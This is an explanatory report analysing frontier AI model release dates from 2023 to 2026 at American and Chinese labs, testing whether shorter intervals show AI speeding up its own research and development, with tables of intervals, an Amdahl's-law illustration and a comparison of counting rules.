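# Do Faster Releases of Frontier AI Models from 2023 to 2026 Show That AI Is Speeding Up Its Own Development?

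## Why would release dates show that AI is speeding up its own development?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it is released. Few companies build them. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), and their competitors in China include DeepSeek and several others. These companies tended to release new models months or years apart in 2023, but often only a few weeks apart by 2026.

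Over the same years, the models became good at programming, and the companies' researchers and engineers began using them to build the next models. Some observers therefore take the faster release cadence (how often a developer brings out new models) as evidence of AI-accelerated development, meaning that models improve faster because AI systems do part of the research and engineering. Taken far enough, that process would end in recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic says in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached that point, but that handing work over to AI already makes the company faster.

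Release dates are useful evidence because anyone can check them, while most of what happens between releases stays inside the companies. But they are only an indirect measure of whether AI is speeding up its own development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), argues that the labs are best placed to track how far AI automates AI research, and that outsiders who infer it from indirect signals would get far less reliable results. Judging how indirect release dates are requires knowing what happens between one model and the next.

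### From one model to the next

Work on a new model starts with research. Teams propose changes to the design, the data or the training method and test them on small models, because full-size trials cost too much. They write the code for an experiment, run it, read the results and choose what to try next. AI agents (models that can run code, use other software and carry out tasks with many steps) can do a good deal of this. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up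 of real training.

Even when code is written quickly, an experiment occupies chips for as long as it runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since its count began in January 2025, but notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. People also still choose the direction of research, since high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents write.

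Other staff collect and clean the training data. They filter out harmful text, delete duplicates and balance the sources. This takes a lot of labour, including some programming that an agent can do.

The next step is pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but which the developer has not yet adapted for any particular use. Once a run has started, it lasts as long as the available chips need to complete the planned amount of calculation, and a better programmer, human or AI, can shorten it only slightly. More efficient code gets more work out of each chip, and faults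 waste less time when somebody finds them quickly. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer working with Claude traced the cause to one obscure setting in about two hours instead of the two to three days this would normally take.

Post-training covers all later training of the base model. Developers train it on examples of a certain kind of task, or let it attempt tasks and reward the good attempts (reinforcement learning). They test the result, adjust, and repeat until the model meets their specification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as requiring a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of labour, so agents can help more here than in pretraining. Since January 2025, a rising share of capability gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer,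 and a falling share from bigger pretraining runs.

Before a launch, the developer tests how well the model performs and how dangerous it is. Agents can run the tests and sort the results, but people still judge the results, and at OpenAI people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Human review can also delay development much earlier. Anthropic has found that, as AI increases the amount of code, the engineers who must check it have become a new bottleneck. The launch also requires work from lawyers, marketing staff and product teams.

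Real development is less tidy than this sequence, because the stages overlap and repeat. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and engineering, in six groups: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Its researchers considered sorting the tasks into pretraining and post-training instead, but decided against it, partly because a task such as writing code for experiments occurs in several stages. Faster coding may therefore save a little time in many places, but not much in any one of them.

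### The argument from cadence

The argument has three steps, and each needs an assumption.

1. AI systems help to build new models. The assumption is that the help is large, and that checking and correcting the agents' work does not eat up the time they save. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.
2. So developers finish each model sooner. This assumes that the faster tasks were the ones holding the model up, and that the team uses the saved time to finish early. It may prefer not to. A team whose experiments take half as long can run twice as many and finish on the same day with a better model.
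3. So developers release each model sooner. This assumes that a finished model goes out at once, or at least that the release lag (the wait between the end of training and the public release) stays about the same. It can change a great deal: Anthropic completed training runs for three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased in early November, according to an assessment by the research nonprofit METR on which The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

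These steps explain how AI could lead to faster releases. Inferring from faster releases that AI is speeding up its own development requires one more assumption, that nothing else has shortened the intervals. This assumption is the hardest to establish, though comparing labs might help to test it, as Ethan Mollick (2026), who studies AI at the Wharton School, has suggested. Step 2 also raises a problem for sceptics, because if a lab uses the time it saves to build better models, AI could be speeding up its research considerably without changing its release dates.

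### Cowen's extrapolation

The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) gave the clearest public statement of the argument in *An AI Breakthrough that Will Go Down in History*, a column for The Free Press. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming. Writing three days later, Cowen, who disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argued that AI had done much of the programming for both models.

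He argued from release dates in an extract on his blog, Marginal Revolution, titled *Recursive self-improvement from AI models*. OpenAI had released a much more powerful version of Codex less than two months after the previous one, whereas gaps of six months or even a year had been frequent before. At that rate, he reasoned, OpenAI could easily release four major updates a year. He expected that after another one or two rounds the model would be able to update itself even faster, so that by the third update of a year the next might take only a month. The latter part of the year could then bring six monthly updates. With AI doing most of the programming, he thought the pace of improvement might become five to ten times higher.

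Cowen himself listed several things that would limit the speed-up. The models need human guidance, a legal department may have to approve a release, and somebody has to draw up a marketing plan. Data pipelines, product integration and safety testing cause delays, and energy and computing power cost money. The extrapolation depends on how much these would reduce the speed-up, which he did not work out.

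The dates support Cowen's argument less than they seem to. OpenAI released the earlier model, GPT‑5.2‑Codex, on 18 December 2025 (*Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex*, 2025), 49 days before the later one. But the coding model before that, GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, had come out on 19 November (*Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max*, 2025), only 29 days earlier, so the interval within this line of models had just grown longer. Cowen does not say which releases were six months or a year apart. If he had whole generations of models in mind, he was comparing the gap between generations with the gap between models in a single line.

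His case looks stronger if it rests on how much GPT-5.3-Codex improved on its predecessor. By OpenAI's own figures, scores rose from 64.0% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and from 38.2% to 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer by sight. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, the score rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls the model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". The help it describes is more modest than that phrase suggests. OpenAI's team used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, diagnose test results and manage the deployment. Engineers used Codex to find bugs in the software around the model, and a researcher had it write a quick analysis of how much work the model got done per turn. OpenAI says this greatly sped up the team, but the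 announcement doesn't include the number of days saved. Ars Technica, in *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026), called headlines that said "Codex built itself" an overstatement, since some other software firms already used AI for similar tasks.

OpenAI also wrote that the recent gains build on research projects "spanning months or years". Much of the work behind the model must therefore have begun before the 49-day gap. Codex may well have sped up the last part of that work, but the length of the gap does not show how long all of it took.

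### What a faster stage does to the whole cycle

Suppose a developer needs 180 days per model and completes the stages one after another: 40 days of research, 90 of pretraining, 30 of post-training and 20 of testing. If AI halved the time for research and post-training and left the other stages unchanged, the interval between models would fall to 145 days.

| Stage (invented figures, in days) | No AI help | AI halves research and post-training | Research and post-training take no time | No AI help, existing base model reused |
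|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Pretraining | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Post-training | 30 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Testing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 145 | 110 | 90 |

Doubling the speed of 70 days of work shortens the 180-day cycle to 145 days, a cut of about 19% rather than the half that "twice as fast" suggests. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can become. If a share *p* of the cycle becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 70/180, or about 0.39, and *s* is 2, so the cycle becomes 1.24 times faster. However large *s* becomes, the cycle can't become more than 1.64 times faster. Anthropic cites the same law to explain why human review now holds up its work.

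To halve the interval, the developer would have to save 90 days. Research and post-training together last only 70, so cutting research time by more than half helps, but some of the saving has to come from pretraining or testing. If AI halves research and post-training and testing still takes 20 days, pretraining must shrink from 90 days to 35. AI might help shorten pretraining by making the training code more efficient, but a larger stock of chips might also shorten it. The result depends on how long each stage lasts, and a lab where people's work fills most of the cycle has more to gain from agents.

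The last column of the table weakens the argument from release dates, because a developer can get down to 90 days without any help from AI if it skips pretraining and builds its next release on a base model it already has. The interval between releases can also be shorter than a development cycle. Two teams that each take the full 180 days but start 90 days apart will together release a new model every 90 days.

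So the intervals could have shortened for at least four reasons other than AI's help. A developer can post-train an existing base model repeatedly, and each round can yield a release without the months of pretraining. Competition can pull a launch forward or redirect staff towards it. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code-red" soon after Google launched Gemini 3, and *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* recounts that he told employees to put improving the models ahead of plans for advertising. Version naming can turn what might have been one release into several, and the programmer Simon Willison joked in *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* that the promised era of less confusing names had not lasted. Money also buys computing power, which lets a developer train faster or train several models at once. Benjamin Todd describes this loop as a flywheel in *Are the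 last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, since more revenue pays for more computing power.

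## How far have the intervals between releases shortened at each lab?

Developers now sell several models side by side and update them at different times, so this section counts only the public release of each new version in a developer's strongest general line. These lines are GPT for OpenAI, Opus for Anthropic (after Claude 2 and 2.1), and Gemini Pro for Google (after PaLM 2, and continuing in Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon). Each interval therefore runs from a model to its successor rather than from a large model to a cheaper one.

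A model counts from the day ordinary paying customers, not just selected testers, can use it, even if the developer still calls it a preview. It also needs a new name or number, so OpenAI's updates of GPT-4o in August and November 2024 don't count. Nor do cheaper tiers such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI advertises as offering "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard token prices.

Two models fit the rule badly. GPT-5.3-Codex is a programming model, but the table includes it because it was the first model numbered 5.3 and the strongest OpenAI sold at the time. Claude Fable 5 started a new tier above Opus in June 2026. The table still tracks Opus because Fable was sold alongside it at a higher price and did not replace it.

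The release dates up to mid-August 2026 come from Epoch AI, which lists one for every model it scores. Later dates come from developers' announcements and the press. Epoch's dates sometimes differ from the launch day. It dates the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to 25 January 2024, but OpenAI presented the model on 6 November 2023, so the table uses that date. Smaller errors remain. For example, Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus four days after the date Epoch gives. Errors of this size hardly affect intervals of two months or more.

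| Developer | Model | Public release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | – |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 Nov 2023 | 237 |
| | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 189 |
| | GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | 290 |
| | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 161 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 |
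| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 11 Jul 2023 | – |
| | Claude 2.1 | 21 Nov 2023 | 133 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 100 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 448 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 |
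| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 57 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | 60 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 17 May 2023 | – |
| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 13 Dec 2023 | 210 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 May 2024 | 153 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 Feb 2025 | 267 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 54 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 232 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 93 |
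| | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 236 |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 Nov 2026 | 28 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | – |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 233 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 Sep 2025 | 277 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 207 |
| Alibaba | Qwen-14B | 24 Sep 2023 | – |
| | Qwen2-72B | 7 Jun 2024 | 257 |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | 104 |
| | Qwen2.5-Max | 25 Jan 2025 | 128 |
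| | Qwen3-Max | 24 Sep 2025 | 242 |
| | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 20 Apr 2026 | 208 |
| | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 29 |
| | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 Aug 2026 | 75 |
| | Qwen4-Max | 16 Nov 2026 | 106 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 12 Jul 2025 | – |
| | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 117 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 82 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 83 |
| | Kimi K2.7 Code | 12 Jun 2026 | 53 |
| | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 34 |
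| Zhipu | GLM-4.6 | 30 Sep 2025 | – |
| | GLM-4.7 | 22 Dec 2025 | 83 |
| | GLM-5 | 11 Feb 2026 | 51 |
| | GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 55 |
| | GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun 2026 | 70 |

The next table gives the median interval in days for each lab and year, with the number of intervals in brackets. Each interval counts toward the year it ended in. A dash marks years with fewer than three intervals, which are too few for a meaningful median.

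| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – (1) | – (1) | 129.5 (4) | 56 (6) |
| Anthropic | – (1) | – (1) | 111 (3) | 60 (5) |
| Google | – (1) | – (1) | 232 (3) | 93 (3) |
| DeepSeek | – (0) | – (1) | – (1) | – (1) |
| Alibaba | – (0) | – (2) | – (2) | 90.5 (4) |
| Moonshot | – (0) | – (0) | – (1) | 67.5 (4) |
| Zhipu | – (0) | – (0) | – (1) | 55 (3) |

### OpenAI and Anthropic

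None of the three American labs has enough releases in 2023 or 2024 to calculate a separate median, so their intervals are combined here. The six intervals in those two years range from 100 to 237 days, with a median of 171. The 14 intervals in 2026 have a median of 58.5 days, about a third as long.

The figures for 2025 make OpenAI and Anthropic look slower than they were, because they leave out some of the labs' best models, which came from other lines. OpenAI released two reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer), o1-preview in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025. o3 scored well above GPT-4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic went 448 days without a new Opus, but it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that time, and both outscored Claude 3 Opus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later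 outscored Opus 4.1 as well. With all these models included, the 2025 median falls to 98 days at OpenAI and 75 at Anthropic, so the drop from 2025 to 2026 is smaller.

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, only 12 days after Opus 4.8. Parekh's newsletter of 2 September, *'New and Improved' in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154* (2026), reported that Fable 5.1 had come out that week, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Anthropic therefore had more launches at the top of its range than the Opus dates suggest, but the Fable models did not follow one another any faster, with intervals of about 84 and 69 days.

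The intervals between GPT releases shortened abruptly in late 2025. Releases up to GPT-5.1 came at least 98 days apart, while GPT-5.2 and each release since have come no more than 77 days after the one before. GPT-5.2 appeared 28 days after GPT-5.1 and 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in the same weeks as Altman's "code-red". Pressure from Google explains that first short gap at least as well as help from AI does.

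Neither company has shortened its intervals steadily since then. OpenAI's five intervals from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra were 56, 28, 49, 77 and 56 days. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI's intervals therefore lengthened during 2026, from an average of 44 days for the first three to 69 for the last three. One reason is that OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems, less than two months before it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, there would have been two shorter intervals instead of the 75-day one.

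At Anthropic, the five intervals between Opus releases, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, were 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. They shortened until May and then lengthened. The next will probably be longer still, because Opus 5.5 was already 68 days old in the last week of November and no newer Opus had appeared on the Arena leaderboard, where users vote on anonymous answers. The leaderboard information comes from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site.

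When a lab has only five or six intervals, a single delayed launch can hide or create a modest trend. The choice to count GPT-5.3-Codex as a release matters even more. Without it, 84 days separate GPT-5.2 from GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's median for 2026 rises from 56 to 75 days. OpenAI's gaps that year would still be much shorter than in 2023 and 2024, but it would no longer look faster than Anthropic.

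The GPT line got six new versions in 2026, more than the four a year in Cowen's February forecast. He also thought six monthly updates were possible in the latter part of the year, but the second half had brought only three new versions by late November, with 56 and 75 days between them.

Cowen's figure of six is right if cheaper tiers are counted. OpenAI launched six releases: GPT-5.6 on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes Sol and Luna as faster, more affordable models trained with methods similar to Astra's. They offer Astra's advances at lower prices, so they are hardly the sort of major update Cowen had in mind.

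The gaps between releases didn't narrow during 2026. They should have if AI did more of the work as the year went on and the labs used the time saved to release models sooner. This counts against the simplest version of the argument from release dates, though the labs may have used that time to make better models instead.

The faster cadence also affects customers, because labs withdraw older models sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT and Codex for 14 October, less than six months later.

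### Google

Google has released its Pro models at very uneven intervals. Gemini 2.5 Pro came 54 days after Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro came 232 days after that. The next two versions took 93 and 236 days. The 236-day gap was longer than either of Google's intervals in 2023 and 2024. Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in between, but it said in September that it would no longer do so, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

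Gemini 4 Argon has two possible release dates. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it for Google on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that only a small group of testers, trusted partners and government users had access then. Google opened the model to paying developers and subscribers on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu announced its general release. The later date fits the rule. Counting from 30 September instead would shorten the gap only from 236 days to 223.

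Google also gave Carbon to selected cybersecurity companies first, in late October, and released it generally on 10 November, the date of Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The general release came 28 days after Argon, Google's shortest interval in the table. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* describes Argon as the less advanced of the two, and Google still recommends Argon for most ordinary work, so they may be better understood as two tiers of one generation than as a model and its successor. On that view, Google took 264 days to get from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Carbon.

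While Google released no new Pro model, it kept updating Flash, its faster and cheaper line. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on 19 May, 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September, at intervals of 63, 23 and 20 days. 3.7 Flash scored 157.1 on Epoch's index, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 154.6, so these updates were more than minor maintenance. For a few weeks, a Flash model was probably the best Google model available to the public. If 3.7 Flash is counted as Google's flagship, there is a gap of 175 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then three quick releases.

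This is the clearest run of shrinking intervals among the American labs in 2026, but it soon ended. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up for software developers, describes Gemini 4 Hydrogen as the replacement for the Flash line and dates its release to 12 November, 71 days after 3.8 Flash. It dates Gemini 4 Neon, which sits between Hydrogen and Carbon, to 18 November. Google released the three models in nine days and had evidently prepared them side by side.

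### The Chinese labs

A group of labs can release models more often because each lab gets faster or because more labs take part. The Chinese figures show how much the number of labs can contribute. 凤凰网's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, counts at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers between the start of 2026 and 22 September, an average of one about every nine and a half days. The headline's average of one every six days also includes OpenAI and Anthropic.

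The ten Chinese developers averaged 2.8 releases each (28 in total), or one about every 95 days. By the same article's count, Anthropic released eight flagships in that period and OpenAI six. The average Chinese lab therefore released models considerably less often than either, although the group as a whole released them much more often. Ten more labs releasing at the same pace would have halved the group's average gap between releases without any lab speeding up.

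The text doesn't list the 28 models or their developers, so its definition of a flagship is hard to check. Under the table's stricter rule, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu had 11 releases up to mid-August. The rest must mostly be from other developers or counted under a looser definition.

Some of those other developers are recent arrivals at this level. Moonshot first appears in Epoch's data in July 2025 and MiniMax in February 2026, though both companies are older. Tencent and Xiaomi also had models on the Arena leaderboard in November. But Baichuan and 01.AI, two of the Chinese developers that Epoch lists for 2023, have no models in its data for 2025 or 2026.

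Releases also come in clusters. 凤凰网 reports that four Chinese labs launched flagships in the week before the Spring Festival and another four between 20 and 24 April. Epoch's dates confirm most of this. GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen 3.5 Plus appeared within six days in February, and Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6 Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro within five days in April. Several labs are unlikely to have finished development in the same week by chance, so some of them probably timed their launches around the holiday or around each other.

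The individual labs' release pace is harder to establish than that of their American rivals. Epoch lists only the models it has scored, which leaves out some releases, such as DeepSeek V3.1 of August 2025, so the true intervals may be shorter than those in the table. Its data end in mid-August 2026.

DeepSeek shows little sign of speeding up, with intervals of 233, 277 and 207 days between its main V models. Counting V3.1 would split the longest interval. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came out just 25 days after V3 but belongs to a separate line. DeepSeek often updates a model without changing its name, as it did with V4-Pro on 13 August 2026. V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, was on the Arena leaderboard in November.

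Alibaba's strongest line is now Qwen Max. The preview of Qwen 3.6 Max came 208 days after Qwen3-Max, although Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Plus and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from a tier below, in between. The next Max version followed after 29 days, and the two after it took 75 and 106 days. TecAdmin dates the latest, Qwen4-Max, to 16 November. Alibaba released more Max models in 2026 than in 2025, but the intervals between them have grown since May.

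Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has a median interval of 55 days for 2026, almost the same as OpenAI's. Its three intervals that year range only from 51 to 70 days, and the last was the longest. GLM-4.6 came out only in September 2025, and Epoch's data omits most earlier GLM models, so there is no good basis for saying how much faster Zhipu's releases have become since 2023.

Moonshot's intervals seem to shrink, from 117 days to 82, 83, 53 and 34. But the two shortest depend on counting Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model that was the first model numbered K2.7. Without it, the intervals are 117, 82, 83 and 87 days, the last being the time between Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was on the leaderboard by late November, but IT之家 does not give its release date. A release in August would mean Moonshot kept up the faster pace, while one in November would make the interval its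 longest in 2026.

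## How much does the count depend on what is called a release?

The table of release dates covers one line of models at each lab. Most published counts include more models, and they differ on how much faster releases have become. For 2025, they differ even on whether releases became more frequent.

### Three counts of the same years

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts the flagship text and reasoning models of seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It leaves out image and video models, and counts a family of models that a lab launches on the same day as one release. The count runs from GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and gives 8 releases in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in 2026. The 2023 figure therefore leaves out about ten weeks, and the 2026 figure covers about six and a half months.

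The Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, on Mehmet Baykar's website, covers ten labs and contains far more models. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated page from an AI search service, reports 21 releases from the tracker for 2023, 55 for 2024, 84 for 2025 and 55 for the first seven months of 2026. Keenable warns that its extraction may contain errors. It says the tracker covers public frontier language models and excludes research versions and fine-tunes (existing models retrained for a narrower purpose).

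"Frontier" is a loose label in the tracker, which lists 223 releases, 63 of them from OpenAI alone. At least 55 of those date from 2023 or later, because only eight of the tracker's releases are older. The stricter rule in the previous section gives 11 OpenAI models up to the same day. The tracker also includes 32 releases from Mistral, a French lab that Segreto leaves out.

The investment firm ARK put the average gap between releases at 13.5 days in 2024, 17 days in 2025 and 11 days in early 2026. These gaps correspond to about 27 releases in 2024, more than twice Segreto's count, and about 21 in 2025, fewer than his. ARK's rule for what counts as a release therefore can't simply be a looser or stricter version of Segreto's.

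| Average gap between releases, in days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto (seven labs) | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to 16 July) |
| Tracker, from Keenable (ten labs) | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 (to 31 July) |
| ARK | – | 13.5 | 17 | 11 (early 2026) |

The tracker's gap for 2026 is 212 days divided by 55 releases.

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of releases doubled by Segreto's count, rose by about half in the tracker and fell by about a fifth by ARK's count. If the pace up to mid-July continues, Segreto's total for 2026 will reach about 43, nearly 80% more than in 2025. Keenable extrapolates the tracker's total to 94, only 12% more than in 2025. The speed-up would therefore seem to have nearly ended by the tracker's figures, but to be continuing almost as strongly as before by Segreto's. When Keenable counts only models that take the lead on a benchmark index, the average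 gap between them lengthens from 15.8 days at the end of 2025 to 28.2 in July 2026.

Some trackers include many more models below the flagships. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* lists 6.7 releases a month for OpenAI over the 90 days to about mid-October 2026, or roughly 20 releases. OpenAI released one new flagship in that period, GPT-6 Astra.

The rule can also affect whether a particular lab appears to have sped up. Segreto finds that Google's average gap between releases widened in 2026, but *Plotting AI model release cadence*, a count from June 2026, shows Google's pace nearly flat through 2025 and then rising sharply in the second quarter of 2026. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash but no new Pro model in that quarter, so the increase probably consists of lighter models. The same piece acknowledges that "reasonable people will draw this line differently".

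The sources also differ on which models count as frontier. Segreto and *Plotting AI model release cadence* count no frontier release from Meta since Llama 4 in April 2025. But *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, counts Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 of July 2026 as a frontier launch.

Many people who count releases let the developers decide what qualifies as one. *Visual reference for frontier large language models*, a chart on the forum LessWrong, separates new models from updates mainly by how developers describe and market them. One rule in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* counts only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. This rule is stricter, but it still relies on the version numbers that the companies choose.

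### Whole numbers and point releases

OpenAI took 877 days to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 392 days to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so its releases became 2.2 times faster if only whole-number versions are counted. If every version in the table of release dates is counted, the average interval fell from 219 days to 56 over the same two periods, which is 3.9 times faster. The results differ because OpenAI released three versions between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but six between GPT-5 and GPT-6.

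The other American labs show even less acceleration between whole numbers.

| Developer | From one whole number to the next | Days | Versions in between, same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 3 |
| | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 392 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | 237 | 1 |
| | Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4 | 444 | 0 |
| | Opus 4 to Opus 5 | 428 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro to 2.0 Pro | 420 | 1 |
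| | Gemini 2.0 Pro to 3 Pro | 286 | 1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon | 329 | 1 |

These figures count Claude 3 Opus from its launch on 4 March 2024, four days after the date in the table of release dates. Anthropic took almost as long to reach Opus 5 as Opus 4, and nearly twice as long as it took to reach Claude 3. But it released five numbered versions of Opus between Opus 4 and Opus 5, after releasing none between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4. (Claude 3.5 and 3.7 appeared as Sonnet models.) Google's interval shortened once and then lengthened. All three labs took between eleven and fourteen months to reach their latest whole-number version, so the short gaps between releases at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 come mostly from dividing a generation into more versions.

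The comparison shows that a company can greatly shorten the intervals between its releases by changing when it launches models and how it numbers them. It doesn't prove that development failed to speed up, because a new whole number doesn't represent a fixed amount of improvement. OpenAI could have called GPT-4.5 "GPT-5". If a point release in 2026 brought as much improvement as a whole-number release did in 2023, the labs really were moving faster, and only benchmarks can show whether it did.

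Segreto thinks this is partly what happened. He says the labs stopped saving everything for an annual flagship and began releasing smaller steps, a change they can make only once. He expects the next halving to need something new, such as faster training runs or research that automates itself. The record since late 2025 fits his explanation fairly well, because OpenAI's intervals fell abruptly and then stopped falling, as they would after a single change of policy.

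Counting separately named variants as releases can also shorten the average interval. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's numbered versions came 42 days apart on average. OpenAI also released two programming variants in that period, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (six days after GPT-5.1) and GPT-5.2-Codex (seven days after GPT-5.2). Including them reduces the average to 21 days.

### Models sold side by side

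Selling models in tiers has a similar effect on the count. Anthropic now has four tiers. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, the company recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks, Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday work, Haiku 5.5 for large numbers of the simplest jobs, and Fable 5.2 for work that is hard, complex or long.

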